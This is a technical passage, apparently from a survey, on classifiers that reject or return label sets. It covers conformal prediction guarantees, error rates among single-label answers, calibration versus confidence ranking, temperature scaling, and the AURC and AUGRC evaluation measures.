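Separate cut-offs evened out the misses but produced a few more two-label sets. The increase was small partly because the classifier's error rate was already close to 5%.

The same method works for groups defined by the input, such as men and women, if the operator chooses the groups beforehand. In the spam data, the sets from the single cut-off missed the true label for 6.70% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% of those with many. Vovk recommends that a typical group contain at least about 100 cases. Within each group, the guarantee again holds on average over held-out sets.

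### Why no method can cover every individual input

A patient would like the set to contain the true label for 90% of patients exactly like her. When inputs are continuous, so that no input recurs exactly, a method can guarantee this for every distribution only by returning nearly all the labels.

To see why, suppose a method has the guarantee, and pick any input x and any label y. Now change the distribution so that each case has a one-in-a-billion chance of being x with label y. Under the new distribution, an input equal to x is certain to have label y, so the method must include y there at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 labelled cases have at most a one-in-a-million chance of containing the added case. The labelled cases are therefore distributed almost identically under the old and new distributions, so the method must include y at x almost as often under the old one. The difference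 shrinks to zero as the added case is made rarer.

The argument applies to every label, so with ten labels the set contains at least nine of them on average. A method that ignores the data does equally well by returning all ten labels 90% of the time and none otherwise. Any method with the guarantee for all distributions must return sets this large on average, even when the actual distribution is smooth and simple.

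*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) refers to a large literature in which the stronger assumption of a smooth distribution makes label coverage at each input approach its target as the data grow. Without such assumptions, a weaker goal is possible, such as 90% label coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs, however the group is defined. Split conformal prediction at a 1% error level achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 10% of it. The drawback is that the sets must be large enough for 99% label coverage across all inputs. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), earlier work has shown that relaxed versions of the goal are also inherently difficult.

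### How often single-label answers are wrong

With 95% label coverage, a single-label answer is usually not right 95% of the time, though many people would infer that it is. *Classification with Reject Option*, by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, derives the correct figure for problems with two labels, after several papers had used different formulas.

With two labels, a set contains none, one or both of them. An empty set always misses the true label and a two-label set never does. If σ is the error rate among single-label sets, the overall miss rate is therefore

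α = share of empty sets + σ · share of single-label sets,

and rearranging gives

σ = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

If a binary classifier produces prediction sets for 1,000 inputs at a 5% error level, 50 sets miss the true label. Suppose 400 sets have one label and 600 have both. The two-label sets can't be wrong, so all 50 misses fall on the single-label sets. A system that acts on single-label sets and rejects the rest would then have a selective risk of 50/400, or 12.5%, which is two and a half times the error level. Empty sets lower the selective risk because they always miss the true label but are rejected. If 2% of sets are empty and 98% have one label, the selective risk is 3/98, or 3.1%.

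With more than two labels, a set of several labels can also miss the true label. Some of the misses then occur in these sets, so the formula gives an upper limit on σ instead of its exact value.

The conclusion is less discouraging than it sounds, because the formula also shows how to estimate σ without labels for the new inputs. If a classifier processes N inputs and returns e empty sets and s single-label sets, the estimate is

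(N · α − e)/s.

For 1,000 inputs, a 5% level, 10 empty sets and 600 single-label sets, the estimate is (50 − 10)/600, or 6.7%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest plotting it against the rejection rate for many values of α, so that users can choose a balance between the two. They call the estimate unbiased, which isn't quite right for a ratio of two random counts, but it approaches the true value as N grows. It is unreliable when s is small.

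This also works for groups of inputs, since we can count the empty and single-label sets among women, for example. It doesn't work for classes, because the class of a new input is unknown, so the share of empty sets within each class is unknown too.

According to *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning* (2015), the major drawback of conformal prediction is that the risk it controls ignores the reject option. The paper's method directly controls the error rate among single-label answers, but its guarantee is asymptotic. An operator with an additional labelled set can instead apply the binomial bound on selective risk to these answers.

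### Correcting for a finite held-out set

The formula for σ requires the true miss rate, which equals α only on average over held-out sets. For the held-out set in use it may be higher. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues therefore run the classifier at a lower level,

α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

so that the true miss rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. With 500 held-out cases, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the lower level is 4.5%. A target of 5% needs at least 600 cases, because with fewer α′ would be negative. The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a 5% target and 999 cases, it requires a level of 1.1%, while the binomial calculation allows 3.9%.

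With the same probability, the error rate among single-label answers is then at most

(α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets,

where both shares are those at the lower level. The published formula has α′ in place of α, which the paper's own derivation doesn't support. Suppose that 40% of sets at the 4.5% level have one label and none are empty. The published formula gives a limit of 11.3%, but the argument supports only 10/40, or 25%. The difference matters, because a classifier run at a 4.5% level has a miss rate of about 4.5% on average and exceeds that for nearly half of all held-out sets. A limit based on 4.5% can't hold with 95% confidence.

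Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues illustrated the basic formula in three experiments:

- **Full conformal prediction on 1,055 chemicals.** The score of a label was the distance to the nearest example with that label. Starting from 100 examples, the method predicted 200 others, and they repeated this 100 times. At best about 40% of the sets had one label, so no choice of α could bring the rejection rate below about 60%. Some rejection rates occurred at two values of α, with different error rates, and the smaller α gave the lower one.
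- **Split conformal prediction on the spam data.** A random forest learned from 500 messages, another 500 set the cut-off, and 100 served as a test, with 1,000 repetitions. Very low error rates were possible, though perhaps at an unacceptable rejection rate.
- **Repeated updates on 20,640 records of Californian housing.** The system started with 200 training and 300 held-out cases. Over ten rounds it received the labels of each batch it had predicted, and the training set grew by 100 cases a round.

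The estimate of σ was noisy at high error levels, where many sets were empty and few had one label. The experiments illustrate the average case rather than the correction. With 300 or 500 held-out cases, the correction would leave no usable level for a 5% target at 95% confidence.

In the paper's terms, a two-label set is an ambiguity rejection and an empty set is a novelty rejection. The term "novelty" suits the distance score, since an input far from every example of both classes gets an empty set, but it doesn't suit a score based on class probabilities.

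### Learning a better score

Label coverage holds for any score, so learning can focus entirely on making the sets more useful. The choice of score greatly affects how useful they are. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2026) reports ImageNet experiments with a ResNet-152 network. One baseline added labels in order of estimated probability until the probabilities summed to 95%. Its sets averaged 45 labels and had a label coverage of 96.8%. Split conformal prediction with the estimated probability as its score had a label coverage of 95.0% with an average of 2.3 labels.

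With exact posteriors, the probability score gives the smallest average set. But a set of two labels may need a person's attention just as much as a set of five, and then the number of single-label answers matters more. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a score for the objective

share of sets with more than one label + λ · average set size,

which they aim to make small at a given label coverage. Here λ is the weight on size.

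The method scores labels by giving each possible set a reward and a penalty. The reward is η times the total estimated probability of the labels in the set. The penalty is λ per label, plus 1 if the set has more than one label. For any η, the set with the highest reward minus penalty consists of some number of the most probable labels, and raising η never removes a label from it. A label's score is the lowest η at which it enters this set. To find all the scores for an input, the algorithm plots the penalty of the best set of each size against its total probability and takes the slopes along the lower convex hull of the points. Once the labels are sorted by probability, this takes time proportional to the number of labels.

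Suppose inputs A, B and C are equally common and λ = 0.2. On C, adding only the second label increases the penalty by 1.2 and the probability covered by 0.26, a ratio of 4.6. Adding all three remaining labels increases them by 1.6 and 0.72, a ratio of 2.2, so the three labels enter together. The second label of B enters at a ratio of 2.6, and the other labels of A enter at 16. A cut-off of 2.4 therefore gives the sets in the bottom row.

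| Score | A | B | C | Label coverage | Average size | More than one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability, threshold 0.26 | {1} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | 79.3% | 1.67 | two thirds |
| Singleton-optimised, cut-off 2.4 | {1} | {1} | all | 79.3% | 2.00 | one third |

Both scores have the same label coverage. With the new score, the classifier does not answer C and gives B a single label, which is wrong 52% of the time. Whether this is an improvement depends on how valuable an extra single-label answer is.

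When λ is very large, the method reduces to the older probability score. When λ = 0, the set contains only the most probable label if the largest probability exceeds a threshold, and all the labels otherwise. This is Chow's rule applied to estimated probabilities, with the threshold chosen for label coverage instead of a rejection cost.

Wang and colleagues tested the method at a 5% error level on ImageNet, on microscope images of kidney cells in eight classes, and on multiple-choice questions with four options answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They chose λ on a separate tuning set, which preserves the guarantee, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The values in the last column come from the formula for single-label answers. Empty sets were too rare to affect these values.

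| Data | Score | Average size | More than one label | Highest possible error among single-label answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Probability | 2.27 | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| | Singleton-optimised | 2.48 | 37.0% | 7.9% |
| | λ = 0 | 249 | 24.9% | 6.7% |
| Kidney cells | Probability | 2.65 | 78.8% | 23.6% |
| | Singleton-optimised | 2.85 | 63.8% | 13.8% |
| | λ = 0 | 4.93 | 56.2% | 11.4% |
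| Multiple choice | Probability | 2.43 | 67.5% | 15.4% |
| | Singleton-optimised | 2.48 | 58.7% | 12.1% |
| | λ = 0 | 2.63 | 54.4% | 11.0% |

The new score produced many more single-label answers and only slightly increased the average set size. Label coverage was about 95% in every row, but the error rate among single-label answers could be as high as 23.6% on kidney cells with the probability score. The actual rate may be lower because sets with several labels also sometimes omit the true label. With λ = 0, the larger sets contain every label, so the last column gives the actual error rate, apart from rounding.

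Label coverage also varied with the size of the set. Wang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets into five size ranges and measured the largest gap between the label coverage in a range and the 95% target. For ResNet-152 with the probability score, the gap was 19.7 percentage points. With the singleton-optimised score and λ chosen to reduce the gap, it was 3.9 points, and the sets averaged 3.4 labels.

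### Training the network for small sets

A score like this one uses the network's probabilities as they are, but one can also train the network to produce small conformal sets. Ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't optimize for set size, and the conformal steps can't go directly into the loss because they sort scores and check each label against a hard cut-off.

Wang and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues (2022) and Shi and colleagues (2025) for direct optimisation of this kind. Stutz and colleagues imitate the conformal procedure inside each training batch. They use one half of the batch to set a provisional cut-off and the other half to measure the size of the resulting sets. They replace the sorting and the test against the cut-off with smooth functions, so that they can use the gradient of the set size to update the network's weights. After training, they discard the provisional cut-offs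 and run ordinary split conformal prediction on held-out cases. The coverage guarantee comes entirely from this last step, so a poor approximation during training can make the sets larger but can't invalidate the guarantee.

Kiyani and colleagues (2024) keep the probability score but replace the split conformal step with a training procedure that optimises set size. The guarantee then needs a separate argument, because the ranking proof applies only to a score fixed in advance.

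### Conformal risk control

Label coverage treats every miss alike, although leaving out a malignant tumour is worse than leaving out a harmless cyst. Conformal risk control, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* includes among the extensions of the method, replaces the miss with any loss between 0 and some maximum B that never increases as the set grows. It takes the smallest cut-off for which

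(total loss on the held-out cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new input is then at most α. Adding B accounts for the largest possible loss on that input. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, 99 held-out cases and α = 10% allow nine misses, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

Suppose that missing a malignant tumour has a loss of 1 and missing a cyst has a loss of 0.2. With 99 held-out cases and α = 0.05, the total held-out loss may be at most 4, for example from two missed tumours and ten missed cysts. Like the basic guarantee, this one holds on average over held-out sets. It also requires that the loss never rise as the prediction sets grow. Selective risk has no corresponding property, so the method doesn't apply directly to it.

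## Which kind of calibration each method needs

A conformal set contains the true label at the guaranteed rate even when the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong, but Chow's rule needs those probabilities to be accurate. For example, a system that rejects whenever its confidence is below 70% makes good decisions only if answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Other reject rules need weaker calibration than this, and some label sets need stronger, so the common advice to calibrate a model before adding a reject option is useful for only some methods.

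### Three strengths of calibration

Top-label calibration concerns only the label the classifier would answer with. For every confidence level t,

P(the answer is right | stated confidence = t) = t.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose one bin holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 91% are right, and another holds 400 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 60% are right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 · 0.04 + 0.4 · 0.10 = 0.064.

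Class-wise calibration applies the same condition to the stated probability of each label, whether or not that label has the highest probability. Calibration of the whole probability vector is stronger still. Among all inputs that receive the same vector, each label must occur at the rate given in that vector. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) also mentions calibration for each predicted label and within sub-populations.

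Top-label calibration can hide large errors. Suppose a classifier with two labels always states a confidence of 80%. It predicts both labels equally often, and is right 90% of the time when it predicts label 1 and 70% of the time when it predicts label 2. It is calibrated for the top label but not for either class. At a rejection cost of 0.25, rejecting its label-2 answers would lower the average loss from 0.20 to 0.175, but a stated confidence of 80% doesn't justify rejecting them. The separate thresholds that Fumera and colleagues proposed for each class would solve this.

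Even class-wise calibration may not be enough with three labels. Suppose a model assigns the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the labels in all six possible orders, equally often. If the second-ranked label follows the top label in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 1, the true posteriors are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Otherwise they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. For each label, all three assigned probabilities are then correct on average. But at a rejection cost of 0.45, the best rule accepts half of these inputs and rejects the other half.

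Calibration is different from consistency of the loss. A consistent loss leads to the right decisions if training minimizes it over all functions. Cross-entropy is consistent, but a real network trained with it can still be poorly calibrated. Choosing a threshold on a held-out set is also different from calibration, because it changes which answers the system gives but not the probabilities it states.

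### Matching the need to the method

Charoenphakdee and colleagues observed that Chow's rule with a stated cost c requires only that the top probability be on the correct side of 1 − c. If the model is calibrated for the top label, Chow's rule is the best rule that uses only the stated confidence. A rule that uses more information may still do better, as in the example with two labels. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) starts from the problem that predictions with the same calibrated confidence can differ in their risk of being wrong.

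| Method | What the probabilities must get right |
|---|---|
| Chow's rule with a stated cost | whether the top probability is above 1 − c |
| Target acceptance rate | the order of inputs by risk |
| Limit on selective risk | the order of inputs by risk |
| Label set with a penalty per extra label | whether each runner-up is above the penalty |
| Label set with penalties that depend on groups | the whole vector |
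| Conformal set | nothing for label coverage; the order of input–label pairs for small sets |

The rules for a target acceptance rate and a limit on selective risk need only the order, because held-out inputs supply the threshold.

Label sets depend on probabilities that top-label calibration ignores. Suppose a model outputs 0.48, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17 for input B from the opening section, whose posteriors are 0.48, 0.46, 0.04 and 0.02. Chow's rule makes the same decision for both vectors. But if each extra label carries a penalty of 0.2, the best set according to the model's probabilities is {1}, with an expected reward of 0.48, while the correct set {1, 2} has 0.74. With Karlsson and Hössjer's grouped penalties, the threshold for a label depends on the total probability of its group, so the rule requires the whole vector.

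The same mistake makes conformal sets larger. With correct posteriors for A, B and C, a threshold on the probabilities gave a label coverage of 79.3% with an average of 1.67 labels per set. With the wrong probabilities for B, the same coverage requires a threshold of 0.22, and the sets become {1}, {1} and all four labels, an average of 2.00. Applying the same increasing function to every stated probability leaves the sets unchanged, because the threshold moves with the scores.

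### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

A classifier's confidence can be calibrated without ranking inputs by risk, or rank them perfectly without being calibrated. Fisch and colleagues point out that a model that always states the base rate is calibrated but not necessarily accurate. In the earlier example, four equally common groups of inputs have conditional risks of 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, so the classifier is right 82% of the time overall. The table compares three ways of stating its confidence, all with the same answers.

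| Confidence stated for the four groups | Average loss at c = 0.15 | Selective risk at 50% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 90%, 80%, 60% (correct) | 0.105 | 6% |
| 82% for every input | 0.150 | 18% |
| 99.9%, 99%, 97%, 90% | 0.180 | 6% |

The constant confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate safe inputs from risky ones. At a fixed cost of 0.15 it rejects everything, which is the best decision without more information. The overstated confidence ranks the inputs correctly, so it does as well as the correct confidence when the operator asks for half of the inputs to be accepted. At the fixed cost, however, it accepts everything, which is worse than rejecting everything.

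Labelled held-out data can repair only the overstated confidence. The operator can learn that answers given with 97% confidence are right 80% of the time, and either correct the probabilities or raise the threshold from 85% to, say, 98%. Both lead to the same decisions at this cost, but the corrected probabilities also work when the cost changes. No function of the score can repair the constant confidence, because all inputs have the same score.

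### When temperature scaling changes the order

Many recalibration methods leave the classifier unchanged and adjust its stated probabilities. If a method applies a strictly increasing function to the top probability, the system accepts the same inputs as before at any given acceptance rate. Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases but can be flat, and histogram binning replaces all values in a range with one number. Both create ties, which the system has to break at random or by some other rule.

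Temperature scaling is the most widely used calibration method. A network computes one raw score, or logit, for each label and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number T before the softmax, usually chosen to make the correct labels of held-out examples as probable as possible. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even and a T below 1 makes them more extreme, but neither changes the predicted label.

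With two labels, the top probability is

1/(1 + exp(−d/T)),

where d is the difference between the two logits. It rises with d at every temperature, so the order of inputs can't change. Inputs with differences of 1 and 2 have top probabilities of 0.731 and 0.881 at T = 1, and 0.583 and 0.661 at T = 3.

With three or more labels, the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give this example:

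| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two rivals at a moderate distance, and the second has one very close rival and one distant one. At a low temperature, the order depends on the distance to the closest rival, so the first input ranks higher. At a high temperature, it depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, so the second ranks higher.

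Raising the temperature T from 1 to 3 reverses the confidence ranking of every pair of inputs that crosses between those temperatures, and the number of such pairs depends on the network. The two inputs in the table, for example, swap at a temperature of about 1.7 and stay swapped at every higher one. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps affect only a vanishingly small share of inputs, since two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. The argument fails because this doesn't limit how many pairs cross between 1 and 3.

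### Does recalibration improve rejection?

Rabanser's August 2025 thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, tested this on CIFAR-100. It compared softmax response, with and without temperature scaling, to Self-Adaptive Training and an ensemble of five networks. The gap in the table comes from plotting accuracy on accepted inputs against the acceptance rate. It is the area between a method's curve and the curve for an ideal ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one.

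| Score | Small network: calibration error | Gap | ResNet-18: calibration error | Gap | WideResNet-50: calibration error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

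On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. Self-Adaptive Training left the network with a much larger calibration error but a smaller gap. The ensemble had the smallest gap on every network, which Rabanser attributes to its better ranking. Part of the improvement may come from the ensemble's accuracy, because ensembles usually make fewer errors and this kind of gap tends to shrink with the error rate.

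The thesis concludes that recalibration by an increasing function can't reduce the gap, and it treats temperature scaling as such a function in practice. Two months later, Rabanser and Papernot described the effect as limited rather than absent. The thesis also recommends binning and vector scaling, which gives each label its own adjustment, to improve the ranking. But the later paper warns against both, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which both methods consistently made the ranking worse.

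Results from November 2026 on small language models fit the same pattern. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-0.6B to 0.032 with a logistic function of one confidence measure, the entropy of the model's probabilities, and to 0.014 with a function of three confidence measures. However, the scores that worked better for rejection were those that better separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding information about the order of the answer options gave a calibration error of 0.025, no better than before, but lowered the mean squared error of the confidence from 0.221 to 0.204. Mean squared error also depends on how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, so the new information probably improved the ranking.

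Multicalibration, a stronger form of calibration, would improve the ranking too. It requires the probabilities to be right within many subgroups of inputs, not just on average. In the example where label-1 answers were right 90% of the time and label-2 answers 70%, calibration within the two groups would require confidences of 90% and 70%, which would rank the label-1 answers higher. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a theorem by Gollakota and colleagues (2025) that links failures of multicalibration to a second model's success at predicting the first model's errors. This suggests testing whether a model trained on the classifier's mistakes predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does. If it does, a learned rejector has information left to use.

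Rabanser and Papernot also state a bound, for every acceptance rate, on the loss from bad ranking. Their proof omits a division by the acceptance rate, so at 10% acceptance the bound should be at least ten times as large as published.

### Repairing a poor confidence score

Some accurate networks have confidence scores that rank their answers very badly, and a small adjustment can fix the ranking. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested adjustments on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers without changing the classifiers themselves. For each of ten random splits, they tuned each adjustment on 5,000 labelled images and tested it on 45,000.

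Their best method doesn't use the softmax function. For each image it subtracts the average logit from all the logits and divides the results by their p-norm,

(|z₁|ᵖ + … + |z_K|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where z₁ to z_K are the centred logits. The largest of the resulting numbers is the confidence score. The only setting to tune is p, and the best values were mostly between 4 and 6. Dividing by the norm amounts to giving each image its own temperature. If no setting clearly beats softmax response on the tuning images, the operator keeps softmax response.

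Cattelan and Silva chose p to give the best ranking rather than the best calibration. They also tried temperature scaling, with T chosen either to fit the labels, as usual, or to improve the ranking. The ranking error in the table is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one.

| Confidence score | Ranking error, EfficientNet-V2-XL | Ranking error, VGG16 | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
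| Softmax response | 0.440 | 0.184 | 0.131 |
| Temperature chosen to fit the labels | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.030 |
| Temperature chosen for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.104 |
| Normalised logits, with softmax | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.108 |
| Normalised logits, largest value | 0.169 | 0.202 | not a probability |

EfficientNet-V2-XL was chosen because it had the worst ranking in an earlier comparison. With softmax response, its error rate never fell below 5%, however many images it rejected. With the normalised score, it could accept 55.3% of images at a 2% error rate. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, no other method beat softmax response.

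Of the 84 networks, 58 improved by a meaningful amount. Ranking error fell by an average of 0.037 with the temperature fitted to the labels, 0.058 with the temperature chosen for ranking and 0.069 with the normalised score. The temperature fitted to the labels gave by far the best calibration but the smallest improvement in ranking.

These figures also show that temperature scaling can change the order of inputs more than the CIFAR-100 results suggest. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, a single temperature removed more than half of the ranking error. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which leaves far more room for inputs to swap places than two or three classes would, and the way a network was trained seems to matter too.

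Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that improved most after tuning had been underconfident, while those that often gave very high confidence tended to rank well. They had expected the networks that ranked badly to be overconfident. An underconfident network may, for instance, spread too much probability over hundreds of labels that are almost certainly wrong, and that total is a poor guide to whether the top answer is right. A low temperature or a large p reduces the influence of these labels, which explains why the various repairs helped the same networks. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the cause is training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct label to all the others. They did not test this by retraining.

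The normalised score is itself a learned rejector with a single parameter. On ImageNet, tuning it on fewer than 500 labelled images gave nearly the full benefit, whereas SELE and loss regression used half of the training data in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues. Someone who compares a learned rejector with raw softmax response on a network like EfficientNet-V2-XL could therefore credit the rejector with a gain that tuning one parameter would also provide.

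### Rejecting to keep the probabilities right

Sometimes the probability is the answer. A patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer will probably not develop it, so "no cancer" is the most accurate prediction, but a doctor may want to act on the 30%. An ordinary reject option favours patients whose outcome is nearly certain. Fisch and colleagues instead reject the patients for whom the stated risk itself is unreliable. Their goal, which they call selective calibration, is

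P(Y = 1 | f(X) = t, accepted) = t,

where f(X) is the stated probability of label 1. A prediction of 30% is acceptable if 30% of the accepted patients who receive it develop cancer.

They illustrate this with a toy model that has two features. The first is uniform between 0 and 1 and equals the stated probability. The second is a yes-or-no feature that the model ignores. If it is "yes", the stated probability is correct. If it is "no", the true probability is higher by a fixed amount, capped at 1. Suppose this amount is 0.2 and 70% of inputs have a "yes". Accepting only those inputs reduces the average calibration error from about 0.05 to zero, but the error rate falls only from 25.6% to 25.0%. A threshold on the stated probability can't achieve this calibration, because "yes" and "no" inputs occur in the same proportions at every value.

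Fisch and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and train a separate network, the rejector, to choose which inputs to accept. The rejector minimises an estimate of the calibration error among accepted inputs, subject to a minimum acceptance rate, and needs only about a thousand held-out examples. Ordinary recalibration usually works well on inputs like those in the training data, so they concentrated on inputs that differ from them. They trained the rejector on data altered in various ways, such as with the image changes common in data augmentation, and tested it on kinds of change it had not seen.

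In experiments on image classification and lung cancer risk, the method reduced calibration error, averaged over acceptance rates, by 18% to 25% compared with simple confidence-based rules. The theorem guarantees only that some rejector always meets the required acceptance rate without increasing the calibration error, which accepting every input already does. The evidence for an improvement therefore comes from the experiments, and it depends on whether the alterations to the training data resemble the changes that occur in use.

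A rejector trained only for accuracy can make calibration worse. Thresholding the model's confidence doesn't change the accuracy at each accepted confidence level, so a calibrated model stays calibrated. But in the earlier example, a learned rejector might learn to reject the label-2 answers, which are right only 70% of the time. The remaining answers are right 90% of the time, while the model's confidence in them is still 80%. Anyone who uses the model's probabilities then needs to recalibrate them on accepted inputs.

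## How rejection and label sets are evaluated

A reject score can work well at one acceptance rate and badly at another, so a comparison at a single rate depends on which rate the researcher picked. Hendrickx and colleagues divide existing measures into those that fix the rejection rate and those that cover a range of rates. Most measures that cover a range summarise the risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against acceptance rate.

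### The curve and the area under it

For each k from 1 to n, the classifier accepts the k of the n test cases with the highest confidence scores, and R(k) is the share of those it gets wrong. The curve plots R(k) against the acceptance rate, k/n. Its right-hand end is the classifier's ordinary error rate. A good score makes the curve fall towards the left, and a score unrelated to errors leaves it flat on average.

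The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average of these selective risks:

AURC = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(n))/n.

Lower values of this measure are better. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the same formula to language models.

Suppose a classifier gets one of ten cases wrong. If the error has the highest confidence, the selective risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, and their average is 0.293. If the error ranks fifth, the first four risks are 0 and the rest run from 1/5 to 1/10, so the average is 0.085.

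Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different area, the AUGRC. It is the area under the curve of the generalised risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all cases instead of the number accepted. When the error ranks first, the generalised risk is 1/10 at every acceptance rate, so the AUGRC is 0.10. When it ranks fifth, the generalised risk is 0 at four of the ten rates and 1/10 at the other six, so the AUGRC is 0.06.

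| Rank of the only error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the error from first to fifth place cuts the AURC by 71% and the AUGRC by 40%.

### The objections to AURC

Selective risk is the right measure for a patient whose scan the system has already accepted. Traub and colleagues argue against averaging it over thresholds, because such an average should describe cases before anyone knows which ones the system will accept. For those cases, they say, the relevant measure is the probability of a silent failure, an answer that is both wrong and accepted.

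Their practical objection is that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. In a large test set, an error made with more confidence than a share q of all cases has a weight of −ln(1 − q) in AURC and q in AUGRC. An error made with more confidence than 99% of cases therefore counts 6.6 times as much as one at median confidence under AURC, but only about twice as much under AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues also require a measure to improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays the same. They measure ranking quality by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. They use three rankings of 20 predictions to show that AURC fails this requirement.

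| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The classifiers in the top two rows have the same accuracy and AUROC, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The classifier in the bottom row is less accurate than the one in the top row and ranks its answers worse, yet its AURC is lower.

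AURC gives confident errors a lot of weight, which also makes it sensitive to mistakes in the test labels. If a test set has 1,000 cases and its 50 errors are all ranked last, the AURC is 0.0013. If one of those errors moves to the top, perhaps because someone mislabelled an easy image, the AURC rises to 0.0087, almost seven times as high, while the AUGRC rises from 0.0013 to 0.0022.

Traub and colleagues found a case like this on CIFAR-10 when they compared Deep Gamblers' abstention output with a dropout score, which is the uncertainty of the prediction averaged over several runs of the network with random parts switched off. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC, but the dropout score had the better AURC, mainly because of four confident errors among Deep Gamblers' 446. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

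### How AUGRC depends on accuracy and ranking

The generalised risk averaged over all acceptance rates is the probability of a silent failure when two cases are drawn at random. The second case sets the threshold, and the first is a silent failure if it is wrong and ranks above the second. This can happen in two ways. Let a be the accuracy.

- The threshold case is right. The probability that the first case is wrong and the second right is (1 − a) · a, and the wrong one ranks higher with probability 1 − AUROC.
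- Both cases are wrong. This has probability (1 − a)², and the first ranks higher half of the time.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = a · (1 − a) · (1 − AUROC) + ½ · (1 − a)².

(Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC as the probability that two random cases are either both wrong or in the wrong order. That probability is twice the AUGRC.)

For the ten cases with one error in fifth place, a is 0.9 and the AUROC is 4/9, because four of the nine right answers rank above the error. The formula gives 0.055 and the sum above gives 0.06, because the formula describes a continuous curve and the sum uses ten points. The gap shrinks as the test set grows.

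AUGRC equals the last term when the ranking is perfect and half the error rate when the ranking is random. It meets the requirement that AURC fails because, by the formula, it always falls when either the AUROC or the accuracy rises and the other stays the same.

### How much the choice changes the rankings

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. For each dataset, they ordered the scores by their average rank across 500 bootstrap samples of the test cases, drawn with replacement. The top three under AUGRC differed from the top three under AURC on five of the six datasets.

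Their other results suggest a smaller effect. On BREEDS, a dataset of 13 broad categories of object, a score based on a Deep Gamblers network ranked joint first under AURC and second under AUGRC when the network had the same training settings for both measures. It moved from seventh to second only when the settings were chosen separately for each measure. Across all six datasets, with common settings and the original test sets, the top three changed only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Some rank changes also reflect tiny differences. On BREEDS, the scores ranked fourth to ninth had AUGRCs between 0.00686 and 0.00698.

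The change on CIFAR-10 matters for learned rejectors because Deep Gamblers' own abstention output rose from eighth place under AURC to third.

### The case for AURC

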